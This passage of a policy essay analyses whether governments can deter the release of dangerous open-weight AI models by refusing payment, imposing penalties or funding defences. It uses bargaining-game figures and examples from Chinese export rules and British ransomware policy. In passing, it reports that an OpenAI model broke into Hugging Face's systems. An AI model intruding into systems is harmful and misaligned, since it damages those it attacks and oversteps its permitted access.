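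The penalty that matters to a Chinese developer is one from Beijing. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports from July 2026 that Chinese regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) about limiting transfers of weights abroad. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the later draft export rules as a sign that Beijing is letting open models flow but showing that it could stop them. Washington would have to bargain with Beijing for such a penalty, and Beijing could ask for something in return.

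The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has also suggested sanctions on Chinese developers for distilling American models. A developer that expected these sanctions whether or not it released its weights would gain nothing by withholding the weights.

Anonymous release is even harder to punish. An employee or a thief can upload weights without giving a name, and a developer that wants to publish could do the same and call it a leak. The government could fine the developer whenever its weights appear online, whoever uploaded them. That would discourage staged leaks and careless security, but it would also punish companies whose weights were stolen. People who publish out of conviction may not care about the fine. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* similarly says that a ban on payments does not affect hackers with political motives.

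A court case may take years, and by then the harm is done. The penalty can only deter a developer that expects it before publishing the weights, so the law has to exist by then.

A badly aimed penalty would also punish useful work. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey in which nearly half of the start-up founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. It also reports that an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and that the company investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because hosted models had blocked the work. The article argues that governments should punish conduct, such as theft, and leave the technology alone. Tech Policy Press also calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should still have to reduce the risks to acceptable levels.

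The narrowest version of that rule would penalise a developer only for publishing a model that failed an independent danger test. Even this might face a free-speech challenge in American courts. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

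### Lowering what a threat can earn

A payer can also reduce E by preparing defences before a release. Companies can fix the flaws that a model would find, and hospitals can make sure they could keep working through an attack. This lowers the most that anyone can earn by threatening a release, including foreign states and anonymous thieves.

The table uses Harstad's game again, with δ at 0.9 and equal bargaining power.

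| Measure | C | E | Price | Games that end in release | Payer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 55 | 81% | 55 |
| Penalty of 8 | 2 | 100 | 51 | 95% | 51 |
| Penalty of 15, with no believable threat | −5 | 100 | None | None | 0 |
| Defences that prevent 60 of the harm | 10 | 40 | 25 | 64% | 25 |

The large penalty gives the best result, but only against holders that the payer can find and punish. Defences help in every case. They cut the payer's expected loss by 30, so they are worth buying if they cost less than that. They also protect against the next holder and against a release without negotiation.

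The British plan pairs its ban with help of this kind. The Cabinet Office promises £90 million so that small and medium-sized businesses can use the National Cyber Security Centre's services. It estimates that cyber attacks cost British organisations almost £15 billion a year, so the spending would pay for itself if it cut that cost by 0.6% for one year. Government Technology reports that a state task force in North Carolina usually travels to the victim and helps it recover, which can take weeks. Victims that expect such help can more easily refuse to pay.

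The payment ban and better defences work better together, though Computer Weekly treats defences as an alternative to the ban. A promise not to pay is most believable when refusing would do little harm.

*You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law and Economics, argues that American policy focuses too much on chips and too little on identity systems, monitoring and security tools, where AI systems interact with the rest of the world. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also want society to prepare, and they call for technical safeguards and new standards for open models.

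Paying an actor to keep a model's weights private can give others time to build defences. Finke suggests progress in preparedness as one possible condition for relaxing limits on AI development, and a payer could use the same test to decide when to stop paying. This approach suits hacking better than biology, because a company can patch a known flaw in weeks, whereas protecting a population against a new disease is likely to take much longer. E may therefore stay high for the models a payer fears most.

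### Does refusal gamble with an irreversible release?

The no-payment rule applies to holders with a negative release value, who would lose by carrying out their threat. A holder such as Moonshot, which probably would publish, could receive compensation under the scheme. Critics can still fairly object that one wrong guess about a bluff would put dangerous weights online permanently.

Paying doesn't remove the risk either, because the holder keeps a copy. If there is a 15% chance that the weights come out even after payment, then paying 40 to avoid a harm of 100 is worthwhile only if q, the probability of release without payment, is above 55%. The threshold would be 40% if payment guaranteed that the weights stayed private.

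Besides refusing to pay, a government could order a domestic laboratory to keep its weights private, and an export order like the one in June would presumably also cover a public upload. Neither step works against a thief or a foreign laboratory. If a thief had a model that could help start an epidemic, a government might well pay regardless of what the law required. The better protection is to stop anyone from stealing such a model.

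### Do penalties drive holders away?

Penalties can backfire if they make parties want to avoid an agreement. Finke argues that signatories are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little control over their own affairs. In Qiu and colleagues' game, developers leave the market when the rules become extreme. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the world towards Chinese models.

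This objection is strong if the penalty applies only to those who join, because a developer that signs would give up a release value of 10, get nothing for it and become liable to fines. If the penalty covers everyone, a developer that stays out and publishes faces it too. With a penalty of 20 and a one-in-four chance of suffering it, publishing outside the agreement is worth 5, so any benefit above 5 is enough to persuade the developer to join, compared with 10 without the penalty. The penalty reduces the reward needed, but a holder that is hard to punish still needs a reward.

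Members also need a way out, or fewer will join. Finke recommends four months' notice for a treaty on training, so that the other signatories could stay ahead if an outsider began building a large data centre. Four months also suits an agreement on weights, because open models trail the frontier by about that long. By the time a developer's notice ended, most of the value of publishing would be gone, so it would gain little by threatening to leave. It could avoid the wait by giving notice before it finished training, so the four months should start only when independent testers have assessed the finished model.
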